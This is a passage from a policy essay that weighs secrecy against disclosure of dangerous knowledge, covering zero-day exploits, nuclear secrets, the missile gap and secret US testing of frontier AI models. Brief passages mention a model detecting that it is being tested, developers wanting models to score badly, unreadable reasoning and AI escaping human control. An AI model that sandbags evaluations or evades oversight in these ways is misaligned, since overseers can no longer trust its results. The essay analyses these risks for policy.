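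Their historical examples leave little doubt that some people want such weapons, but also show a limit of withholding specifics. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan took it as a sign that the weapons were useful and began developing them. American worry about bioterrorism later prompted al-Qaeda to start its own programme. Neither learned a method from these statements, so redacting technical details would not have helped.

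### How much one detail adds

Most dangerous projects need several pieces of knowledge. Lewis and colleagues argue that one piece is less hazardous when many others are still missing, and that the hardest piece to discover is the most hazardous. That piece may be a broadly useful technique or practical laboratory know-how. An editor who deletes the headline result but keeps the paragraph on how the team finally got the experiment to work may therefore leave in the more hazardous information.

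In 2001, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mice reported that adding one gene to the mousepox virus let it kill vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so the result suggested a way around the smallpox vaccine. Another group at the same institution thought the result had been predictable. But what is obvious to pox virologists may not be obvious to an attacker, and Lewis and colleagues think the paper supplied a large part of what an attacker would need to know. Some experts still thought the paper had done more good than harm, because it showed that vaccines alone wouldn't be enough and prompted work on drugs.

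Software security researchers have measured what happens when knowledge of flaws becomes public. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) used data from 11 million Windows computers running antivirus software from Symantec, where both researchers worked. Symantec had logged the programs that consenting users downloaded from February 2008 onwards, including malicious ones that nobody recognised at the time. The researchers searched this log for earlier copies of malicious files that Symantec had since linked to particular flaws. If a copy had appeared before the flaw became public, they counted it as a zero-day attack.

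The study found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, 11 of which nobody had known to be zero-days. The attacks lasted an average of 312 days before disclosure and ranged from 19 days to 30 months. For 15 of the flaws, the attacks reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million machines. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000.

This is good evidence that many criminals lacked the knowledge and used it once they had it, but the upper figure exaggerates the effect. The researchers counted downloads before disclosure and antivirus detections afterwards, which are different measures. A detection is also an attack that the software noticed, so the damage may have grown much less than the count. Somebody had already found all 18 flaws worth attacking, which is true of very few published flaws. Disclosure usually comes with a patch, which attackers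 can also study.

The ten months of secrecy were the dangerous period for the organisations that attackers had specifically targeted. Disclosure deprived whoever held the exploit of its use. Bilge and Dumitras note that some buyers paid for exploits in instalments and stopped paying once a patch appeared.

Lbath and colleagues found short delays in recent years, which fits the older finding that criminals watch disclosures closely. The delays show how soon attacks follow a disclosure, but not how many more attacks occur.

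### Why software's habit of openness may not suit AI

Publication helps attackers more in some fields and defenders more in others. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out the factors that decide which. The benefit to attackers depends on whether they would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or from each other, and whether they could understand and apply it. The benefit to defenders depends on how many more people would work on a solution after publication, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it is to get it to everyone who needs it.

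The table applies these questions to a browser flaw, a weakness in master-key lock systems, and AI software that imitates a person's voice.

| Question | Browser flaw | Master-key locks | Voice imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Often, by searching the same code | Some already had it | Skilled ones would, in time |
| Could they use it? | Skilled ones could, and many more with a ready-made exploit | Yes, with simple tools | Yes, if someone releases the software |
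| Would more people work on a solution? | Yes, the vendor's engineers and outside researchers | A few lock makers | Yes, including banks and phone companies |
| Is there a good solution? | Nearly always | Yes, a different kind of lock | Only partial ones, such as calling back |
| How hard is it to deliver? | Easy with automatic updates | Someone has to visit every building | Everyone who answers a phone has to change a habit |

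Nuclear weapons are a more extreme case, because a city can't defend itself better by knowing how the bomb works.

Shevlane and Dafoe observed that AI researchers had borrowed their ideas about disclosure from computer security, where publishing a flaw often favours defence. They thought this could not be assumed for AI research, because AI can exploit weaknesses in people and institutions, which a software patch can't fix, as well as flaws in code. Defenders who study a published text generator may learn to detect its output, but they still have to get a detector to everyone who reads the text.

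The old habit of publishing software flaws works less well now than it did in 2020. Flaws have become easy to find, and maintainers have fallen far behind in fixing them. Publishing the whole backlog at once would bring in more people to write patches, but it would also give attackers thousands of targets before volunteers could check the patches.

Secrecy can also hinder defenders more than attackers, as it did with botulinum toxin. In 2013 two papers described what appeared to be a new type of the toxin that existing antitoxins couldn't neutralise. For that reason the researchers, with the journal's consent, kept its genetic sequence out of public databases, which also kept most laboratories from working on an antitoxin. When other laboratories eventually received the bacteria, they found that the toxin was less novel than the papers had claimed and that an existing antitoxin worked against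 it. Lewis and colleagues suspect that wider disclosure would have done more good than harm.

If a private channel existed, the researchers should have sent the sequence to a few trusted laboratories straight away, which would have corrected the mistake sooner without helping anyone make a weapon. But the bird flu reviewers had no such channel in 2012.

### How long nuclear secrets lasted

On 12 August 1945, six days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the United States released an official history of its atomic bomb project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. The Smyth Report explained the physics of fission, the main ways of separating uranium, the production of plutonium in reactors and how the project was organised. It left out most of the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering, and did not mention implosion, the method used in the Nagasaki bomb to compress plutonium with explosives.

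The project's reviewers had written rules for what could be published. Among other conditions, any fact that bore on making bombs had to be one that about 15 competent scientists, at most five of them senior, could discover on their own within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory. In effect, the reviewers estimated how long each fact could stay secret and released those that others would soon discover anyway.

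The Soviet Union's first bomb, tested four years later, was close to a copy of the American design, which spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed on. So the details that Smyth left out stayed secret from the public for much longer than from the United States' main rival. Most other countries had neither a design nor the enriched uranium or plutonium to build a bomb, so it is hard to tell how much the secrecy delayed them.

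Congress wrote a stricter rule into the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act created a category called Restricted Data, which in the 1954 version covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy. Information is ordinarily classified only when an official acts to classify it, but Restricted Data is "born secret", meaning it is classified from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, until an official acts to release it. On its face, the rule covers even a physicist's private calculations.

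The main test of the rule came in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* prepared to publish Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb. Morland, a freelance writer, had pieced the design together from unclassified sources. The editors asked the Department of Energy to check a draft for technical accuracy. The department replied that much of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

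The defendants argued that any diligent person could find the same facts. The government answered that public facts could become secret once someone combined them. Warren found that no public source correctly described the type of design the United States used, and barred the magazine from publishing the disputed parts.

The order stayed in force for about six months. Other publications then printed the secret and the government dropped its case, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia. The best known, a Madison newspaper, ran a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur who had reached similar conclusions. *The Progressive* published Morland's article that November.

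The secret of the hydrogen bomb's design lasted from the first American test in 1952 until 1979, when two people without clearances worked it out within months of each other. Yet the proliferation that the government predicted mostly didn't happen. Only India and North Korea have since claimed to have tested a hydrogen bomb, and many experts doubt that India's worked as claimed. The most likely explanation is that a country still needs a large industry to build one. Anyone with a computer can run a software exploit, so losing the secret of how one works may matter much more.

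### One holder can end a secret

A secret also lasts only as long as everyone who holds it keeps quiet. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use the Progressive case as an example of what goes wrong when each holder decides alone. Suppose that publishing would do harm worth −1 on some scale, and that each holder's estimate of that value has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each holder then has about a 16% chance of wrongly thinking that publication would do good. With N holders, the chance that at least one of them publishes is

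1 − 0.84^N

This comes to about 50% for four holders, 58% for five and 97% for twenty. Although nobody in the model is selfish or careless, the most optimistic holder decides for everyone, and is likely to be more mistaken when there are more holders. In *Horsepox synthesis*, Gregory Lewis (2018) raised this worry about a laboratory's synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox, and asked whether one scientist in a hundred had gone ahead with work that should have been left alone.

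Bostrom and colleagues propose that people who hold a secret defer to a majority vote or an existing institution, or else demand stronger evidence before acting alone. They object to their own proposal that Daniel Ellsberg, who in 1971 leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, would presumably have lost a vote among colleagues with the same clearance. They suggest that the vote might include outsiders, but this helps little in practice because outsiders would have to learn the secret to vote on it.

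The same arithmetic leads to too much secrecy when any one reviewer can block publication. Suppose a document is worth publishing, by the same margin of 1, and five agencies must each approve it. If each has a 16% chance of wrongly objecting, at least one will block the document 58% of the time. A government that gives every reviewer a veto should therefore expect to withhold many things it ought to publish, even if all the reviewers are sensible.

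### Secrets that AI could work out from public facts

Judge Warren thought that to work out the secret of the hydrogen bomb from public facts, someone had to recognise which facts were relevant, ask the right questions and guess well. He cited the example of G. I. Taylor, the British physicist who calculated the power of the first atomic explosion from photographs in *Life* magazine. The secret was therefore safe as long as few people had Taylor's ability and those who did were working on other things.

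AI systems make that kind of skill easier to obtain, as their results in virology and in turning software patches into attacks suggest. A model can also read thousands of obscure papers, which removes much of the protection that scattered facts and dense jargon provided.

A model can help an attacker work out a secret design without finding the whole answer. Suppose the design involves four choices with five options each, and the attacker can test only complete prototypes. There are 625 combinations, so finding the right one takes about 313 tests on average, or six years at one a week. If a model correctly rules out three of the options for each choice, 16 combinations remain, and the search takes about two months.

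This weakens the case for secrecy most when an attacker can check guesses quickly. Someone looking for a software exploit can test thousands of guesses on a computer in a day, so withholding the exploit may gain only weeks, which officials should use to get a patch out. A model may also suggest which changes would let a virus spread between mammals, but someone still has to run slow, conspicuous experiments to find out whether they do. Withholding the results of such experiments should gain more time, so those results are the details most worth protecting.

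Officials could update the Smyth reviewers' rule by giving a leading model only the public literature, on an isolated system, and measuring how much work it takes to recover the withheld detail. If the model recovered it quickly, that would show that secrecy protects against little except people who don't think to ask a model. A failure would be weaker evidence, because a better model may be released within months, so officials would have to repeat the test. They could also test whether a set of property statements that are harmless individually reveals the method when combined.

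The government's theory in the Progressive case, that public facts become secret when someone combines them, is a bad model for this problem. Under that theory, a chatbot's correct answer about a weapon would be classified as soon as it appeared on the screen, and neither the user nor the developer could know that without asking an official with clearance. No agency could enforce such a rule against open-weight models running on private computers.

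### Mistakes that nobody can take back

A government that keeps a secret can still publish it later, but publication can't be undone. Warren called a similar asymmetry the "disparity of risk". If the court wrongly silenced the magazine, the error could be corrected, but wrongly letting it publish might contribute to a nuclear war. Lewis and colleagues similarly argue that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, since underestimating it tends to do more harm than overestimating it. The opinion article *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* warns that a single well-meaning scientist can irreversibly release a hazard, and that each new citation of a public hazard makes it easier to find. It omits some citations for that reason.

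Taken alone, the asymmetry between the harms of publication and secrecy would justify withholding almost any technical fact, because almost any fact has some tiny chance of contributing to a catastrophe. Suppose an attack would kill a million people. If withholding a paper lowers the chance of the attack by one in 10,000, it saves 100 lives on average. If it lowers the chance by one in 100 million, it saves 0.01 lives on average, and it does much more harm than good if it also delays a treatment that would have saved two people. Officials therefore need at least a rough estimate of how much secrecy would lower the chance of a catastrophe, as well as how bad the catastrophe would be. Harm from secrecy can also be permanent, as when a patient dies for lack of an antitoxin.

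Secrecy also makes it hard to check whether it is justified. When the magazine asked Judge Warren to lift the order, the opinion he wrote in response was classified, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia.

Defenders of secrecy can answer that the public rarely needs the specifics. Warren saw "no plausible reason" why a debate about nuclear policy required the technical details of a bomb. The Federation of American Scientists, which sided with neither party, foresaw that other fields, such as genetic engineering, might produce both means of destruction whose details nobody should publish and policy questions that badly needed public discussion.

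This answer works for most debates, but it doesn't fully address the magazine's argument. Its editors wanted to show that the secrecy was an illusion, and the obvious way to prove it was to print what an outsider had found. They were using a technical detail, the design, as evidence of a property, how easily others could get it. Experts with security clearances could have confirmed that property without the magazine printing the design. Warren offered something close to that, mediation by a panel of two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer or retired judge as chair, but it never took place.

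### Misuse, rivals and test scores

All five claims concern misuse. Governments and companies also keep specifics private to stop rivals from copying them, or to stop developers from training models on test questions. People often give one of these reasons when they mean another, though each requires hiding different details from different people.

| Purpose | Who must not see it | When the reason lapses |
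|---|---|---|
| Preventing misuse | Anyone who might attack | When defenders are protected, or attackers have the method anyway |
| Preventing copying | Competing companies and states | When rivals catch up |
| Preventing training to the test | Developers whose models will take the test | When testers retire the questions |

Whether a detail should stay private depends on the purpose of the secrecy. A company might want to hide a safety method from its competitors, but attackers gain little from it and everyone is safer if rivals use it. The forum essay *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* argues that states should publish such methods while keeping private what makes their models more capable. It acknowledges that some techniques improve both safety and capability, and proposes that developers redact the parts that add capability. The essay also calls for developers to publish evaluation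 benchmarks that anyone can run and the results of attempts to break a model's safeguards. But developers can train on a published benchmark, and attackers can reuse prompts from a full record of successful attacks. The policy makes sense as a response to rivalry, but it needs exceptions to keep benchmarks valid and to avoid helping attackers.

*Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016), an early attempt to divide AI information more finely, separates technical information, such as code and data, from strategic information, such as goals and timelines. It cites Bostrom's view that openness about strategy is probably beneficial, while openness about technical work could intensify a race between developers. It also suggests that a developer might publish the code that defines a system's goal but withhold the code that makes the system good at achieving it. The public could then judge the goal without being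 able to build the system.

Test questions need to be kept secret only from developers, and testers can publish them once a new set is ready. Until then, testers can show them to a hospital or a legislator without harm, provided that the questions don't reach a developer. Questions about virus handling are an exception, because they would still help an attacker after testers stop using them.

Confusing the purposes of secrecy lets people hide a weak reason behind a strong one. A company can cite bioterrorism to hide a poor test result, and a scientist can cite it to keep competitors away from a discovery. Paul Keim, who had chaired the US biosecurity board during the bird flu dispute, called it unethical to impede other researchers for "personal, professional, or commercial motives" in a commentary on the botulinum affair that Lewis and colleagues quote. Officials can guard against this by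 asking which purpose the requested secrecy serves and what event would end it. A company that says it fears misuse but would still object to showing the material to a cleared government laboratory is probably more worried about its rivals.

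## The argument for publishing measured properties

A government that keeps exploits and recipes private can still tell the public what it has measured. The case for doing so has four premises:

1. People who learn about a dangerous capability can do something to reduce the harm.
2. Outsiders catch mistakes in published measurements that insiders miss.
3. Officials and companies misuse a monopoly on the measurements.
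4. A capability property gives attackers and rivals little help.

The case for publication is harder to defeat than the case for secrecy, which fails if any of its five claims is false. Publication has three separate benefits, preparation, correction and honesty, and one may be enough to justify it if attackers and rivals gain little. An official who gave each benefit a 50% chance, and treated them as independent, would see an 87.5% chance of getting at least one. But if a published statement helps an attacker enough, all three benefits together may not outweigh the harm.

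### People who can act on a warning

After the Gender Shades project published error rates for face analysis, IBM updated its system. Hospital managers can buy backups, legislators can approve funding, and other states can prepare or negotiate, but only if they know about the danger. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, whom Transformer quoted in 2025, wanted companies to disclose dangerous capabilities sooner after noticing them, so that the public has more time to prepare.

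Many people who read a warning can't act on it, though. Anthropic and OpenAI had warned that their models were "on the cusp" of helping non-experts create bioweapons. A shopkeeper who reads that has no vaccine to buy, and may stop paying attention after several such warnings. But a health ministry can stockpile masks, and will get the money more easily if voters know what it's for. The warning was also too vague for a ministry to act on, because it didn't specify how much the models help or with which tasks. Officials could reduce needless alarm by publishing results on a fixed schedule, so that readers see a bad score as part of a series rather than a sudden emergency.

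### The missile gap

From 1957 to 1961 many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was building far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird) collects the CIA's histories of the episode and a critical chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan.

The Soviet Union announced its first successful ICBM test in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. That November a secret US estimate predicted that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962. Kaplan found no solid evidence behind the number. Air Force intelligence had earlier predicted about 500 long-range bombers, and when the bombers failed to appear, it applied the same number to missiles.

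The public heard higher figures. In October 1959 the columnist Joseph Alsop wrote that classified intelligence projected a Soviet force of up to 1,500 missiles by 1963, against 130 American ones. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were making missiles "like sausages". In the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, Greg Thielmann recounts Khrushchev's admission to his son that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power. John F. Kennedy made the gap a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign.

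The government had secret reasons for doubt. By August 1958 the Soviets had test-fired only six ICBMs, while the American company Convair estimated that a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was ready. By April 1960 a secret working group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only one, the test range. President Eisenhower also had photographs from U-2 spy planes, whose existence, according to Kaplan, he had hidden from Congress.

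The table compares the secret estimate of February 1960 with the number of launchers that CIA analysts later established.

| Date | Actual launchers | Air Force's estimate | Intelligence community's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, also counts four Soviet ICBMs, while Thielmann counts two at the end of 1960. By either count, the main estimate for mid-1961 was at least 35 times too high.

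The U-2 photographs had covered too little of the Soviet Union to prove that the missiles weren't there. Satellites began to fill the gaps in August 1960. In June 1961, the CIA (1961) still couldn't confirm any launch site beyond the test range, though it had reasonably good evidence for at least two to four. By September, the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961) had lowered the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, though Air Force intelligence dissented with a figure of about 50. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, recalled in a WGBH interview that he and his superior, Robert McNamara, had concluded by March that the gap was in America's favour. Gilpatric made the case publicly in a speech that October.

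Secrecy had misled experts as well as voters. After 1958 the CIA stopped sending its national estimates to contractors, including RAND, which did research for the Air Force. That year's estimate was the most alarming of the series. RAND's analysts checked their conclusions against what they thought were cautious figures of 150 or 250 Soviet missiles, without knowing that the Army and Navy had come to expect only 50 by mid-1961. Meanwhile the United States had started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. Sputnik would have prompted some of that spending anyway, so nobody can say how much of it resulted from the secrecy.

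Eisenhower had a serious reason to keep quiet, because the U-2 flights violated Soviet airspace. But the Soviets had noticed and protested, so the secrecy mainly kept Americans uninformed. After the Soviets shot down a U-2 in May 1960, six months before the election, the flights were public knowledge. He could have announced that analysts had checked dozens of suspected sites and confirmed one, without releasing a photograph or naming a site. Instead, officials repeatedly gave bare assurances that there was no missile gap, and Senator Stuart Symington and other critics concluded that those officials were deluded or misled.

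Analysts with clearances can correct each other's work in secret. In the 1950s the Air Force assumed that a Moscow factory built its Bison bombers in batches of ten. CIA economists noticed that the tail numbers in photographs ran from 10 to 14, then from 20 to 24, then from 30 to 34. The factory was building five at a time, so the Air Force's estimate was about double the true number. But the economists shared the Air Force's belief that the Soviets wanted a huge force aimed at America, and that belief soon led to the missile estimate. A second secret team is much better than none, but it may share the first team's assumptions.

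Confidential briefings didn't correct the public debate either. Day rejects the popular account that officials withheld better information from Kennedy until he became president. If Day is right, a candidate with access to that information could keep using the less accurate figure because voters had no way to check it.

Even an accurate count of missiles could have misled people. Time's *The Missile Gap Flap* called such counting "a meaningless drill in arithmetic", because a country that won't strike first needs a force that can survive an attack, whatever the totals. The early estimates also gave the number of missiles the Soviets could build, which readers easily mistook for the number they would build. When the Defense Department switched to the probable number in January 1960, senators demanded to know why it had changed the measure. AI benchmarks have a similar weakness, since they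 measure what a model can do, not what anyone will do with it. A government should therefore publish its definitions before the first result, and keep publishing the old measure for a while when it adopts a new one.

### Monopolies, advertisements and targets

Whoever controls a measurement can use it to win arguments about money and rules. The Air Force's estimates of Soviet missiles were higher than those of the other services, and they justified building a large American force. Symington's informant, Thomas Lanphier, worked for Convair, which made the Atlas ICBM. Because the estimates were secret, senators who heard the Air Force's figure didn't know that other agencies disagreed with it.

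AI companies have a similar advantage. Wildeford told Transformer that they "both do the homework and grade the homework". OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the document in which a developer reports its safety tests. Its tests also failed to catch an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, or too eager to please. Outside experts might have spotted the problem. Government testers have less commercial incentive, but they can also report selectively, and outsiders can't check the scores on the classified US test.

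Companies can also use published scores as advertisements, much as Khrushchev used his boasts to impress Americans. Independent measurement is the best remedy for flattering self-reported results, such as DeepSeek's. But it doesn't prevent the advertising when a high score is correct, because a government report then becomes an official endorsement of the model's strength. Testers can reduce this effect by reporting broad levels, such as "above the average expert", instead of ranking models by small differences in score.

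A score that matters to a developer also becomes a target, which is one reason for testers to keep their questions private, as CAISI and SecureBio do. If a high score brings extra rules, a developer may want its model to do badly. Keeping the score secret wouldn't remove that temptation, because it comes from the rules, not the publicity.

Publishing results may also discourage companies from testing their systems at all, since a company that skips a test has no embarrassing result to disclose. This makes voluntary disclosure weak. The remedy is to make testing mandatory and have someone other than the developer choose the tests.

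### Spurring rivals

Attackers gain little from learning most capability properties, though an announcement that something surprising is possible can help them a lot. Rival companies may gain more, because knowing how far behind they are can help them decide whether to race.

Suppose a company can spend $1 billion on trying to catch up with the leader, for a prize worth $5 billion. The attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 20%. The company thinks it is equally likely to be four months behind, with a 40% chance of catching up, or sixteen months behind, with a 5% chance. Its average chance is 22.5%, so it races. If a government publishes the actual gap, the company gives up if it is sixteen months behind and keeps racing if it is four months behind. In this example, publication can therefore only reduce racing.

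Suppose instead that the prize is worth $4 billion. The company now needs a 25% chance of winning to enter the race, so it stays out unless it learns that it is only four months behind. With a prize of this size, publication can only increase racing. To predict the effect of publishing, officials would have to know what rivals assume when nothing is announced, and they usually don't.

Theoretical work on races is also mixed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) cites models from the 1980s in which firms that can see each other's progress may leap ahead or become discouraged. In the model from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), knowing exactly what capability superintelligence requires might encourage a confident leader to race, while uncertainty leaves neither side sure of winning. None of these models is evidence of how a real company reacted to a published score.

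The missile gap is weaker evidence of this than it first appears. Gilpatric announced in October 1961 that the Soviets were behind, and their launchers rose from 4 in mid-1961 to 91 in mid-1963. But American analysts estimated that each launch complex took 18 months to two years to build, so work on most of the 91 must have started before the speech.

Silence can also encourage a race, if each side imagines the worst about the other. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a country that holds back makes its opponent substantially less likely to race. AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that matches people at most mental work. The paper cites a finding that neither public rhetoric nor public evidence on investment showed that China was racing towards it. But public evidence can't rule out a secret programme. American analysts had the same problem with missiles until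 satellites covered the Soviet Union. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that once a race begins, it is likely to produce more secrecy and make public debate harder.

Secrecy may not keep rivals ignorant. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that the theft of model weights or algorithms was among the most common events in its games, while people with only public information probably had a limited or flawed picture of what was going on. Secrecy could therefore hide a government's position from its own citizens better than from its rivals. The paper also suggests that mandatory transparency could help even if only officials see the results. That is a fair objection to publication, but officials would still need someone to catch their mistakes.

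### Christiano's case for sharing

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that sharing information about capabilities improves safety much more than it speeds up AI progress. ARC Evals, a testing group he had encouraged from the start, had asked him to set out his reasons. Christiano was thinking mainly of AI takeover, in which AI systems escape human control, so he weighed the benefits of sharing against the harm of speeding up AI, not against the help it might give criminals.

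He wanted testers to share their tasks, their results and their observations of what AI agents did well and badly. He also favored sharing details of agent design that were hard to separate from the results, even if they slightly improved on existing designs. This goes beyond publishing properties, because tasks and designs are technical specifics. ARC Evals was more cautious, and its first report on GPT-4 and Claude left out the transcripts and the details of its agents.

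Christiano thought the benefits were large because many precautions depend on knowing what AI can do. A company that underestimates its model's capabilities will spend too little on protecting it from theft. Even a careful company may rely on a test without realising that the model can detect that it is being tested. Unless there was a dramatic accident, he expected governments to respond mostly to evidence of dangerous capabilities. He estimated that realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk by "tens of percent".

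He expected the harm to be smaller, partly because the people pushing AI forward already knew their models well, so published results would mostly inform outsiders. Enthusiasts were also running short of computing power and trained scientists, so exciting more people would speed up AI progress less than proportionally, whereas policy responds strongly to clear evidence. His "wild guess" was that sharing did five to ten times as much good as harm.

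Part of the estimate rests on an unusual claim about time. If people improve agents today, they use up easy gains that they would otherwise have made later. Christiano guessed that speeding up progress by one day now in this way would give back half a day later, and he was open to anything from 0 to 0.9. He also thought that a day later, when AI is more powerful and people take the risk seriously, was worth at least two days now. The net effect, measured in present days, is

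−1 + g × v

where g is the share of a day given back and v is the value of a later day. With g at 0.5 and v at 2, the gain and loss cancel out. If v is 4, the speed-up is worth one present day, and if g is 0, it costs a full day whatever v is.

Christiano conceded that his post was not a complete or convincing argument, that sharing could attract investment and inspire better research, and that faster progress could leave less time to react. He advised against speeding up agents on purpose. He also accepted that small groups shouldn't act alone against a consensus about risk, and would have become more sceptical of sharing if most people in a relevant community had opposed it.

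The claim about time is weaker in 2026 than in 2023. Christiano expected to get more time back in fields with little investment. Agents were such a field in 2023, but companies have since invested heavily in them. His point about insiders has held up better for public models, which every developer can try. It doesn't apply to a result from an unreleased model, which would be new to rival developers as well as to the public.

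### Total research transparency

The AI 2040 plan of July 2026 recommends publishing far more than measured properties. It assumes that the United States and China have agreed to slow AI development and can each verify what the other is doing. Under its preferred scheme, total research transparency, the public could immediately see almost all algorithms, code, experiments and training runs. Anyone could also buy computing time to run experiments on partly trained models. The model weights, much of the training data and a small amount of other sensitive information would stay inside the data centres.

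To stop anyone from smuggling the weights out, the plan would limit outgoing data to about one megabyte per second and copy all of it into a public record. At that rate, a thief would need nearly 12 days to leak a one-terabyte model, even using the entire connection. The limit would only slow a theft, so detecting one would depend on the public record.

The main reason for this openness is that it should improve decisions. When research is secret, the only experts with the latest evidence work for the companies that officials are trying to regulate. Openness would also make it harder for a company or government to hide loyalties in a model. And it would weaken the motive to race, since a company gains little from a new algorithm if its competitors can see it immediately. For example, many researchers value being able to read a model's reasoning in plain language, but each company has a reason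 to explore faster methods that would make it unreadable. If rivals could copy such a method immediately, the company would have less reason to give up the safeguard of readable reasoning.

The plan acknowledges that algorithms would leak to secret projects. It offers these rough guesses, and admits that security experts should make their own:

| Scheme | What outsiders see | Share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
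|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all the research | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Auditors' reports, partly redacted | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Almost nothing | About 14% |

A fourth option, banning large-scale AI research, would leave no new algorithms to leak. The choice among the other three depends on whether secret projects or bad regulation is the greater danger, and the plan is based on the judgment that bad regulation is. Its acknowledged drawbacks are that companies might avoid research that could embarrass them, and that leading companies and much of the US government would probably oppose it.

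Without the agreement to slow down, the scheme would be much more dangerous. Publishing every algorithm while companies can train whatever they like would speed up all of them, along with anyone building a model for harmful purposes. The scheme is therefore poor guidance for a government acting alone in 2026. Filtered transparency is closer to publishing measured properties, since the auditors could report what a system can do and redact how it works.

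The plan also points out that people learn much more from using a model than from reading about it, which limits how well test scores can inform the public. But giving everyone access to a dangerous model spreads the danger, so a published measurement may be the best substitute while the model stays private.

### Publishing safety methods only

*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* argues that governments should publish safety methods but keep private what makes their models more capable. Suppose the United States invents a better way to detect when a model is being deceptive. If it classifies the method, rival states continue with less safe systems, and an accident with any of them could harm everyone. If it publishes the method, rivals' systems become safer too, and the United States doesn't have to reveal what makes its own models more capable. The essay considers the lost lead small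 compared with the reduction in catastrophic risk.

It doesn't assume that states will do this voluntarily. It calls for legislatures to make this mandatory, an independent authority to decide which methods count as safety methods, and international inspectors to check compliance. Developers would also have to disclose failures of their safety methods.

The claim that publication "costs nothing strategically" is too strong. By the essay's own account, some safety methods directly improve a model's abilities. Even a pure safety method can help a rival move faster, because a state that trusts its system more may give it more power sooner. The benefit could still be much larger than the strategic harm, but that has to be judged for each method.

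The essay would keep capability methods private to preserve a lead, while the AI 2040 plan would publish them because companies race for private leads. The plan's approach is safer only if an agreement limits what rivals can do with the methods, so the essay's approach makes more sense until there is such an agreement.

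## The secret United States test for frontier models

Since June 2026 the United States has kept almost every part of its main test for frontier models secret, including parts that contain no technical details. Whether this makes sense depends on which part is secret. A testing regime has five parts. The criteria are the abilities that testers look for, and the threshold is the level at which a rule or review begins to apply. The test items are the questions and tasks. The results are the scores and the decisions that follow from them. The access list names those allowed to use a restricted system.

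Officials can publish some layers of a test and keep others private. Britain's driving agency publishes the skills its examiners check and the pass mark, which is no more than 15 minor faults and no serious ones. It stopped publishing test routes in 2010 so that learners would practise driving in general instead of rehearsing particular junctions.

| Layer | In a driving test | What the public knows about the US test |
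|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Skills that the examiner checks | It measures "advanced cyber capabilities" |
| Threshold | Faults allowed | Nothing |
| Test items | The route | Nothing |
| Results | Pass or fail | No official list of covered models |
| Access list | Who may drive which vehicles | About 100 organisations had early access to one model in June, but not their names |

### What the order requires

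President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, as published in the Federal Register, gives the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to produce a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework for developers. The benchmarking process includes the threshold for a covered frontier model, and the NSA's director must consult the National Cyber Director (the president's adviser on computer security) and other officials before deciding which models meet it. Under the voluntary framework, developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who get it early.

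The framework is voluntary, so a developer can decline to hand over a model, but Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that the developer can't opt out of the NSA's assessment and may never learn the result. The order also says that its section on frontier models can't be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance, so on paper a company may release a covered model without asking permission.

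Ten days later the government used its legal powers against an AI developer, according to *Complaint* (2026), which opened a lawsuit by Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export-control law to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, with ninety minutes' notice. The directive covered foreign nationals, and Anthropic complied by switching both models off for everyone. Selected partners then got Mythos 5 back, and the department lifted the controls on 30 June. The framework did not exist yet, so these events don't show how it works. But any company deciding that summer whether to join a voluntary scheme knew that the government could use these powers against a company that displeased it.

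### The halt to CAISI's publications

In June, according to press reports, officials also told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter to two White House officials, which his office released as *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). Budd supported the NSA's new role and accepted that some findings would have to stay private. He argued that CAISI should publish the rest because outside researchers build on its work, and because its reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid them.

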